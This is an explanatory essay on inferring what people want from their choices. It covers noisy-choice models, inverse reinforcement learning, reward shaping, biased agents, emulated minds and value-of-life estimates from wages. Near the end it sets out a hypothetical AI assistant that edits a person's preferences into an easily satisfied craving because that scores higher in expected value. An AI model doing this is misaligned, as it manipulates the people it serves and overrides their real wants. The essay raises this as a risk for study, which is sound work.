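Failing the test doesn't prove that she is muddled either, because her preferences may have changed between the two trips. If each month's purchases pass on their own and only the combined list fails, a change in preferences is the more likely explanation. Her preferences could change without her values changing, for example if she read that apples are good for her.

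### Choosers who vary from day to day

The nurse drinks tea on most mornings and coffee on the others, for no reason anyone can see. A strict test would either call this inconsistent or conclude that she is indifferent. The usual solution is to assume that she is more likely to pick the better option, but not certain to:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta U(b))}$$

The sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options the formula simplifies to

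$$\log\frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})} = \beta\,[U(\text{tea}) - U(\text{coffee})]$$

If she picks tea 73% of the time, the left side is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. She might have a utility difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of 1. She might also have a strong preference, with a utility difference of 10, and choose carelessly, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, or have a faint preference, with a utility difference of 0.1, and choose very carefully, with a $\beta$ of 10. Watching her for more mornings would make the 73% more precise, but it wouldn't separate the utility difference from $\beta$.

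Noise in the nurse's choices also reveals the relative sizes of her preferences. If she picks tea over hot water 88% of the time, $\beta$ times the difference in value between them is about 2, compared with about 1 for tea and coffee, so the first gap is twice the second. Had she always picked the better drink, an observer would have learned only the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result and adds that it depends heavily on the noise having exactly this form. If the nurse pays more attention whenever hot water is on offer, the ratio of two partly measures her attention.

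Her choices can fit the formula even if she never makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive it from a person who always chooses what is best for her. Each option has a bonus that varies from day to day and that the observer can't see. Tea, for example, gets a larger bonus when she has a sore throat. If the bonuses follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, her choices follow the formula exactly. Machine learning researchers often derive it instead from a chooser who gets a small reward for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models produce identical data, even for long sequences of choices. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a third derivation, from a chooser with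 limited energy for weighing her options.

So observation alone would not show whether the nurse is making a mistake on the mornings she chooses coffee. Someone acting on her behalf would bring her tea every day if they thought she was, but would ask her first if they thought she had private reasons.

### From single choices to plans

The nurse does most things at work, such as walking down a corridor, because of what they lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a reward function that explains a whole sequence of actions.

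Inverse reinforcement learning needs to be given the situations a person can be in, called states, and the actions she can take in each. It also needs the probability that each action leads to each next state, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a record of what she did. It outputs a score for each state, or for each action in each state. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that these inputs are easy to get wrong. For instance, if someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a program built on the assumption that she knew will infer that she wanted a walk.

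Ng and Russell require each action she took to be at least as good as every alternative, counting later consequences. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because it makes all actions equally good, so they chose the reward under which her behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods instead use the noisy-choice formula, replacing $U(a)$ with $Q(s,a)$, the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and continues from there.

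Suppose the nurse is at her desk. She can stay there, which scores 0, or walk to a junction and then turn left to the ward or right to the records room. Each of the two stretches of the walk subtracts 1 point for effort. An observer considers three possibilities: reaching the ward is worth 3 points to her, reaching the records room is worth 3 points, or neither is worth anything. He thinks these are equally likely and assumes that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

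He works backwards. If she cares about patients, turning left at the junction scores 3 − 1 = 2 and turning right scores −1, so she turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. Setting off from the desk then scores −1 + 2 = 1, compared with 0 for staying, so she sets off with probability 73%. He does the same for the other two possibilities, and then sees her set off and turn left.

| What she cares about | Chance that she sets off | Chance that she then turns left | Probability after he sees both |
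|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Records | 73% | 5% | 4% |
| Neither | 12% | 50% | 8% |

He calculates the last column by multiplying the two chances in each row, then dividing each product by the sum of all three. From seeing her set off, he learns only that she probably wants to get somewhere. Her turn to the left suggests that she cares about patients rather than records. If she does the same the next night, the probability that she cares about patients rises to 99%.

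This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Psychologists use much the same calculation, called inverse planning, to model how people guess each other's goals, and some versions also infer what the other person believes. The calculation can only divide probability among the possibilities on the list. If the nurse goes to the ward because her supervisor sits there and she wants to look busy, and that motive isn't on the list, the observer will still become 99% sure that she cares about patients.

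Real problems have far too many possible rewards to list. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed, treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ward visits and the number of completed charts. It starts from any set of weights, works out how a noisy chooser with those weights would behave, and counts how often each feature would occur. It then corrects the weights:

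$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\text{observed counts} - \text{predicted counts})$$

If the nurse visits the ward four times a night but the current weights predict two visits, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 raises the weight on ward visits by 0.2. The program repeats this until the predicted counts match the recorded ones. Many patterns of behaviour would match, so the method picks the most random (highest-entropy) one, which assumes the least about her beyond the counts. Rawat and Rust show that this gives the same answer as finding the weights that make her recorded actions most probable under the noisy-choice formula.

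The method works well for some kinds of choice. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict nearly 80% of the routes in Pittsburgh taxi journeys they had held back for testing. Google Maps applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16–24%. But routes are an easy case, because everyone can see where the roads go, drivers know roughly what each turning leads to, and most want to arrive soon.

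### What a perfect chooser still hides

The observer can't work out the nurse's reward function even if she has no biases, he knows exactly what she believes and what she can do, and the record of her choices never ends.

An observer can't infer the scale of a nurse's reward from her choices. If her choices are noisy, doubling her reward and halving $\beta$, which measures how reliably she picks the higher-reward option, leaves every probability the same. If her choices are never noisy, the observer learns even less. A nurse who always goes to the ward might value reaching it at 2.1 points or at 2 million, as long as she values the records room less. Two nurses with these different values would make the same choices each night but differ greatly in what they would give up for a patient.

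*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every reward is safe only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If every stretch of corridor earned the nurse 2 extra points and staying at her desk ended the episode, she would have a reason to take the longest route.

A less obvious problem is reward shaping. Under the patient-loving reward, setting off scores −1, turning left scores 2 and turning right scores −1. A colleague might get 5 extra points for reaching the junction and lose 5 for leaving it. For her, setting off scores 4, turning left scores −3 and turning right scores −6. The trip to the ward totals 1 for both women, and at the junction both prefer the ward by 3 points. They therefore behave identically, even in how often they take the wrong turning, though the colleague's rewards make her seem to like reaching the junction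 and dislike arriving at the ward.

In general, anyone can assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and replace the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. What the chooser gains on entering a state she loses on leaving it, so the extra terms cancel from step to step. The total value of every action available in state $s$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$. The noisy-choice formula depends only on differences between actions, so her behaviour doesn't change.

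*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that this is the only remaining ambiguity if the observer knows the noise level and sees every state often enough. Two economists, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, had proved an equivalent result in 2002. The ambiguity is large. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function has 40 numbers. The nurse's behaviour supplies only 30, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so one number per state remains free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions.

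Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of what this freedom allows, in which the nurse's reward for each action in each state is the logarithm of how often she chooses it there. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but it amounts to the theory that she does what she does because she likes doing it, so it doesn't help predict what she would do anywhere else.

People with different values may behave alike until their surroundings change. Suppose builders alter the hospital so that the corridor leads straight back to the desk. The nurse stays where she is, because she would lose a point on each lap and end up back at the desk. But if her colleague gets her 4 points from setting off, the colleague will walk in circles all night. Someone who had watched both women for years before the building work could not have predicted which of them would do this. For the same reason, if two copies of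 the nurse behave identically on the ward, the hospital can't conclude that they have the same values.

Skalse and colleagues find a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a drug relieves pain half the time. If the nurse scores relief at 10 and failure at 0, giving the drug is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if she scores relief at 0 and failure at 10. As long as the odds stay the same, we can't tell from her choices whether she is kind or cruel. If a new version of the drug always works, the kind nurse should give it more often and the cruel one less often.

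They prove that in a new environment, wherever an action's odds have changed, the learned reward for that action could be anything. The proof allows the reward to depend on the action as well as the outcome, which makes the result less worrying than it sounds. If the nurse values relief the same whichever drug brings it, the observer can tell the kind explanation from the cruel one by comparing her choices between drugs with different odds. That assumption seems reasonable for pain relief, but less so for something like a promotion, which people may value differently depending on whether they earned it.

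Finally, choices provide no evidence about situations the chooser never reaches. Someone who sometimes chooses by mistake will eventually try everything within her reach, but someone who always chooses what she prefers may never reach many situations because something better was always available. The nurse has never had to decide whether to let a copy of herself be deleted, so nothing in the record of her human life directly determines how she would feel about it.

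### Ways to narrow it down

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state. This supplies the one missing number per state, and the other rewards can then be inferred from the data. Kang cites a well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines, where the known reward is the cost of a new engine. A study of people who read serial fiction online sets the reward for quitting at zero, which is plausible because someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story.

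Kang calls this a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Which description is right depends on how the model is used. A wrong assumption does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the same actions are optimal under all the shaped rewards, but if the environment changes, the model may predict badly even though it fitted the old data perfectly. A suitable action is hard to find for the nurse. Sitting at her desk may be pleasant on a quiet night and miserable when someone is crying down the hall. An observer who scored it at zero on both nights would mistake her relief at getting away from the desk for pleasure at being on the ward.

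An observer learns more by changing the environment on purpose. Cao and colleagues prove that if he sees an agent act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, he can usually recover that reward up to a constant. In the example, the building work changes the environment, and once the observer has seen the nurse stay at her desk, he can rule out a love of corridors. The result assumes that he knows the noise level and that the two environments differ in ways that affect the value of the agent's actions. Rawat and Rust cite later work showing that, with limited data, the possible error depends on how different the environments are.

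The assumption that the reward is the same in both environments is harder to satisfy. Two people rarely have identical values, and one person's values may change between the two environments.

Watching someone who is still learning can also help reveal their preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a simple world in which one button usually produces an apple and another usually produces a banana. If each button instead gives either fruit half the time, an experienced chooser presses them at random and reveals no preference. A beginner who gets an apple on her first try will tend to press the same button again if she likes apples and switch if she doesn't, because she doesn't yet know that the choice makes no difference. In a larger test, Giles and Chan constructed four shaped rewards that could not be told apart from a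 settled chooser's behaviour, and a program identified the right one from a simulated learner's 500 attempts.

But the program had been told how its subject learned. In another test, a program that wrongly assumed its subject had finished learning did barely better than guessing, which would be right 4% of the time with 25 possible rewards. The nurse's first weeks in a new job might reveal a lot about her, but only to someone who understood how she was learning the job.

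Another method requires her reward to depend only on where she is, not on what she does there, which removes much of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs. A program that had learned by imitating a healthy ant failed completely, while one that had learned a reward of this restricted kind developed a new way of crawling. Kang warns against expecting this in general. The proof that the method finds the true reward also requires that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the states are connected in the right way and that training reaches an exact optimum, and the ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

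The observer could also ask her to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the right kind of noise, comparisons between pieces of any length determine the reward for everything that can happen. This works because a piece can stop halfway, before the shaping terms cancel. The observer might ask whether she would rather walk to the junction and have the night end there or stay at her desk. The nurse would usually say the desk, and her corridor-loving colleague would usually say the junction. In practice, people may find it hard to judge half a walk without thinking about where it was going. The method also relies on what the nurse says, so it is again a problem if she has a reason to lie.

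Many purposes don't require knowing the exact reward, though. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which a model fitted to people who had not received a treatment accurately predicted the behaviour of those who had. Such models can therefore predict some responses to changes that people haven't yet faced. But one experiment tested a school subsidy in Mexico and the other involved online fiction, and both left the rest of people's lives much as before, whereas becoming an emulation would change almost everything about the nurse's life at once.

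## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a biased chooser wants

Alice is hungry and sets off for a vegetarian café. Her route passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in and eats a doughnut. An observer who assumes that people mostly pick what they like best would conclude that she wanted a doughnut or made a random slip. But the shop belongs to a chain with another branch nearer to where she started, and someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. It seems more likely that she wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation.

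Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that can reach this explanation. It allows for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. To model the second, it uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, and a larger $k$ means more impatience. If $k$ is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days (which feels like $3.44) beats $100 in 30 days ($3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes her mind and takes the $100. This can't happen with a constant discount factor, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every extra day.

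Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 10 points when she eats it and costs her 8 a step later, for a total of 2. The café gives her 8 points one step after she arrives. The nearer branch is four steps away, the doughnut shop on her route is five, and the café is seven. With $k$ at 1, her options look like this:

| Option | From where she starts | From the door of the shop on her route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer branch | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | |
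| Shop on her route | 10/6 − 8/7 = 0.52 | 10 − 8/2 = 6 |
| Café | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/4 = 2 |

Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a Naive agent, because she plans as if she would still prefer the café when she reached the door. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated, meaning that she knows she would go in, so she takes a detour. If the detour adds two steps, the café is still worth 8/11 = 0.73 to her, more than the nearer branch. If there were no detour, Beth would walk straight to the nearer branch, and an observer would see her go to buy a doughnut even though she likes the café four times as much.

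The program considers many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness. It updates each one's probability from the observed route, much as the observer did with the nurse in the corridor. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very random or she is Naive and likes the café more, but not enough to resist temptation. If the program doesn't know her beliefs, another possible explanation is that she thought the nearer branch was closed. Beth may have taken the long way round to reach a noodle shop, not knowing it had shut.

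In another test, the same person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them (±7 points) thought she preferred the café. This near-even split suggests that people don't just count choices, but it is weak evidence that they recognise when temptation has led someone to act against her preferences. People were more likely to mention temptation when they knew more about the walker. Among 120 people who had already seen signs that she liked the café, temptation was the most popular explanation for a single trip. Another 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and they favoured false beliefs and plain preferences.

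These comparisons show that the program's guesses roughly match people's. They can't show that either set of guesses is right, since Alice doesn't exist. The program also treats the undiscounted totals, 8 and 2, as what she really wants, and her impatience as a distortion. Someone else could predict the same steps by saying that Alice cares far more about the next five minutes than about the rest of the afternoon, and that she got exactly what she wanted.

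### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They represent a person's wants as a reward function $R$, and whatever turns those wants into actions as a planner $p$. The planner takes $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, the person's rule for choosing actions. They assume the observer knows the whole policy $\pi = p(R)$, and so can predict everything the person will do, but does not see $p$ or $R$ separately.

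He still can't work out $R$. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that fits, namely one that ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ regardless. He can also turn a sensible explanation upside down. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ always picks the best option, $-p$ always picks the worst. A nurse who goes to the ward every night therefore has at least four explanations:

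| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | To help patients |
| Picks the worst option | To avoid helping patients |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Picks whatever pays at once | To do each thing she does, for its own sake |

If she chose perfectly, watching her in new surroundings could resolve much of the ambiguity. It doesn't help here, because each of these explanations already covers everything she would do anywhere. An assistant with no other information could also serve her very badly. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits her behaviour, its help falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst blunder would.

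Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, which they write as $K$. Any explanation $(p, R)$ yields the policy once a few lines of code apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into one of the silly explanations, such as the fixed routine. So

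$$K(\text{silly}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of those extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the silly ones. The sensible explanation is probably a good deal longer, because it has to specify every mistake she makes and how large it is. In one experiment, for example, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that counts this as a mistake has to include those details.

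Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, supported by how much people disagree about what is rational and by the long failure to find a simple recipe. The problem of the upside-down explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture, because that explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible one, so simplicity can hardly separate them. Someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation was very short, but they would already need to know the answer. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run doesn't help either.

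Nobody believes that the nurse hates helping patients and fails every night to avoid it. We can rule this out just by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. The serious difficulty is choosing between explanations that are all fairly sensible. The assumption doesn't settle what Alice wants, for example, because she does reasonably well at getting what she wants under both accounts of her lunch.

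### Learning the mistakes from data

A student starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that assumed impatience was the only cause might infer that the student enjoys late nights, and delete the draft so that the student could have more of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They tried to avoid such errors by having a program learn people's typical mistakes instead of being told them.

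They used simulated walkers on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds of walker were optimal, Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them, and another six were noisy versions of these. The program received 8,000 examples of behaviour and used a neural network to imitate the walkers' planning. In one version it knew the rewards for 7,000 examples, learned the walkers' habits from them, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another it knew no rewards, but started from a network trained on optimal walkers and then adjusted the habits and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward someone would collect by following it perfectly, as a share of the maximum:

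| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that walkers make no mistakes | 67% |
| Assume noisy choice | 80% |
| Learn the mistakes from walks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn mistakes and rewards together, starting near-optimal | 85–86% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | About 0% |

Learning the mistakes was therefore better than making a wrong assumption about them. But the network planned imprecisely. For optimal walkers, the learning methods scored about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the gain from learning. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner scored only 9% when the same walkers were noisy and its assumption about them was wrong, and nobody knows the right assumption for a person.

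Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect the result in the last row of the table. One version without the near-optimal start correctly predicted 72% of an optimal walker's moves on grids with new walls, better than any other method, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A company could therefore predict very well what the emulated nurse will do and still be completely wrong about what she wants.

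To use the most successful version, the company would also need tasks in which it already knew her goal. It could watch her play chess, where she presumably wants to win. The method then assumes that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in every task, but someone who is rash at chess may be very cautious with morphine.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any practical method will use a slightly inaccurate model of the nurse's mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a small error in the model of her mistakes causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

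*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that the noisy-choice formula tolerates any error in the noise level. If the observer only needs to know which actions are best for a person, it is enough for the person to try every action sometimes and pick the best one most often in each situation. Alice doesn't meet this condition if the café is better for her, because she would usually go into the doughnut shop once she was at its door. A program that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption.

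Errors about how much someone discounts the future can be much worse. Suppose the nurse's true discount factor is 0.98, and the observer assumes 0.99. One reward function that fits her behaviour under his assumption gives her an extra 990 points for entering the records room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a step later. He thinks these cancel, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. At her true discount factor, the loss counts for only 980, so a visit to the records room seems worth an extra 10 points, more than the 3 she gets from reaching her patients. An assistant that used this reward function with the correct discount factor would keep sending her to the records room.

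If the two large numbers are made larger, an even smaller error causes the same problem. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, can lead to an inferred reward that has almost nothing to do with the true one. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so the observer is very unlikely to have the exact figure.

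These are worst cases. Nobody would seriously propose a reward of 990 points for entering a records room and −1,000 for leaving it, and a program that preferred modest rewards would avoid this one. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might help, as long as the true reward is still among them. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that small biases can cause enormous errors if they are chosen to do so. But they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so that better models of human psychology would steadily improve the results. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is obscure, and that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide. Nobody has shown whether human choices are closer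 to the worst cases or to the cases that meet Hong and Bhatia's conditions.

Mistakes can even help reveal what a person wants, if the observer understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone with a reward on either side of her and a dangerous hole nearby. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more. Observers misjudge what a biased person wants mainly when they wrongly assume that her errors are just random.

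Uncertainty can help in a similar way. Suppose the nurse has to decide at night whether to wake a doctor, and she does so whenever she thinks the chance of an emergency is above 10%. At 10%, the expected harm of each mistake is equal, so she must regard a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless call. An observer could not learn this if every case were obvious. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that in yes-or-no decisions of this kind, an observer can recover the exact trade-off even from someone who decides imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that he must still assume something about her imperfections. If she thinks the chance is 10% when it is really 30%, and he assumes that her estimates are accurate, he will get the ratio wrong.

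### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people usually want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be enough to infer what someone wants.

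*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one such assumption, called resource rationality, which is that many apparent mistakes come from using limited time and brainpower sensibly. Someone might follow a habit, for example, because planning afresh every morning would take too long. The observer should therefore give more weight to choices made after long thought. The assumption rules out the nurse who always picks the worst option, since a shortage of time wouldn't explain such reliable failure. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea earlier and thought it extremely hard to apply. They also objected that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

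Shared assumptions may also work less well for emulations, because people formed them by living with other people. If a man calmly walks towards his death, his friends assume that he is ill, mistaken or serving a cause. An observer would find it harder to tell whether an emulation who calmly accepts deletion is making a terrible mistake.

### Asking her, and looking inside

Asking Alice what she wants would often help, but speech is behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to it. Before lunch she says she wants the café, at the door she says she wants a doughnut, and that evening she says she regrets it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that people's stated preferences about an experience depend on when they are asked, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. It is sensible to trust what Alice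 says when she is calm over what she says when she is hungry, but that is another normative assumption.

An emulation can provide evidence that a living person can't, because every step of its thinking can be inspected. Armstrong and Mindermann consider another Alice, who holds a strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. Either she wants his money and thinks she has the better cards, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that he will win. She acts the same way in both cases, but someone who could read her program would know which she wanted, because the calculations differ. If she wants the money, she works out her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she works them out from his manner and calls if they are below half.

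He could read it so easily only because the programmer had labelled the variables, and a brain has no labels. Suppose the observer finds neurons in the emulated nurse that fire more when she thinks of the ward than of the records room, and a circuit that picks whichever option makes them fire more. The natural reading is that the firing represents how much she wants each option, but it could also represent dread, with the circuit picking whatever she dreads most. The simulated fly's "valence" number had the same ambiguity, and meant attraction only because of a hand-written rule.

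He can find good reasons to reject the dread reading. The same neurons might fire when she laughs with friends or eats after a long shift. Those are reasons only if he assumes that people generally enjoy such things, but this is about as safe as assumptions get. Evidence from inside the brain could therefore narrow the possibilities a great deal. If someone learned to read an emulated Alice's memory, he could check whether she knew about the nearer branch. He might also rule out the fixed routine by finding that she compared several options before each choice. (Running copies of her along the same street a thousand times would mostly give him more behaviour to explain.)

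But suppose the inspection shows that a plan to reach the café was active until the smell of sugar set off a faster response, which overrode it. The observer now knows that Alice was neither ignorant nor careless. He still has to decide whether the faster response is one of her wants or something that interferes with them, and more detail about her neurons won't settle that. Emulation is still a big improvement, because it removes much of the uncertainty about how she chose.

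### Whether preferences are the right target

Perhaps that question has no answer because Alice has no complete set of preferences to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons when they have to choose. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a rich country without political freedom, may find neither option better without regarding them as equal. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number. Reward functions also score each moment separately, so they can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier.

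Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a choice in three stages. A person judges the options by separate values such as honesty and comfort, weighs these against each other where she can, and then acts. This would suit a hospital worried about value drift, which needs to know whether the nurse still gives patients painkillers to relieve their suffering or now does it to keep the shift quiet. But the three-stage model doesn't make values easier to identify from behaviour, because it has more hidden parts than a single reward function and so can explain the same behaviour in more ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not reveal enough, and suggest using what language models have learned about the meanings of words like "helpful".

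Preferences are also a risky target because a powerful assistant can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying preferences is the only goal, nothing separates a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if the assistant thinks the new wants are very unlikely to be genuine. Suppose it is 99% sure that the nurse's present values are her real ones, and that it can earn 3 points by serving them. It could instead edit her to crave something easy to supply, and satisfying that craving would be worth 400 points if it counted as her real preference. Even if the assistant gives that only a 1% chance, the edit has an expected value of 4 points, compared with about 3 for serving her present values. The assistant might be able to edit an emulation just by changing a file,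 whereas it would have to use propaganda or drugs on a living person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and agreed on by the people affected. They think learned rewards are fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality, but that a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. It could tell Alice that her route passes a doughnut shop and offer her a different route, without first deciding which of her conflicting preferences is the real one.

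This reduces how much anyone has to know about her, but people then have to argue about what a good assistant does. A hospital could similarly judge the emulated nurse by the standards of good nursing, which would be enough for many purposes. But she could meet those standards for years either because she cares about her patients or because she is afraid of being restored from an old file, and the difference might only appear once nobody could restore her.

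## What prices and wages reveal about preferences

Even when observed closely, one nurse's behaviour can fit several explanations of what she wants. Economists often use prices and wages instead, which record the combined choices of thousands or millions of people. Emulated minds would leave this kind of record too if they worked for pay and bought things.

Suppose a hospital needs 100 of its nurses to work on New Year's Eve. Some would do it for an extra $10, and others wouldn't do it for $500. If everyone gets the same bonus, the hospital has to raise it until the hundredth nurse accepts, say at $80. The $80 reflects how this marginal nurse, who only just accepts, trades off money against a night off. The other 99 would have come for less, and those who stayed at home wanted more. The bonus would rise if the hospital needed 200 nurses, or if all the nurses inherited money, even if they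 liked New Year's Eve no more than before.

### The price of a small risk of death

Nobody sells workplace safety by itself, but researchers can compare the pay of jobs that differ in danger. This method is called hedonic estimation, and its theory comes from a 1974 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen. Employers find it expensive to make work safer, so they offer a range of jobs, from safe ones with lower pay to dangerous ones with higher pay. Each worker moves along this range until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra danger. At the job she chooses, the slope of pay against danger is therefore her own trade-off. Researchers estimate it with an equation such as

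$$\text{wage}_i = a + b\cdot\text{risk}_i + c\cdot\text{other}_i + \text{error}_i$$

where "risk" is worker $i$'s yearly chance of dying on the job and "other" stands for things like education and hours. If an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 goes with an extra $1,000 a year, $b$ is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. This is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each accept the extra risk, they receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies. None of them has agreed to die for $10 million.

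OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* pools wage studies with surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. It puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world, in 2022 dollars. The OECD recommends $7.1 million for its mostly rich members. Its previous recommendation, from 2012, comes to $4.6 million after adjusting for inflation and growth, so newer data and different methods raised the figure by about half. Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reports an estimate from American wages of $600,000 to $800,000 for one more year of life.

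The world figure is lower mainly because most people are poorer. The OECD recommends assuming that the value rises in proportion to income, so someone with a tenth of the income is assigned a tenth of the value. That person may want to live just as much but has less money to give up for safety.

Flaws in the data can make the estimates too low or too high. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* explains that insufficiently detailed records of workplace deaths bias them towards zero. For example, if researchers know only the average risk in construction, they will assign the same risk to a roofer and the firm's accountant. Researchers and journals are also less willing to publish results outside an accepted range, so if most of the unpublished results are implausibly low, the published average will be too high.

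Comparing jobs can also mislead. Dangerous work is often dirty or noisy, and part of the premium may be for that. But people with good qualifications can choose safe jobs, which makes the premium look smaller than it would be for the same person. And those who mind danger least tend to take the most dangerous jobs, so a roofer's premium is a poor guide to what a librarian would want to do the same work.

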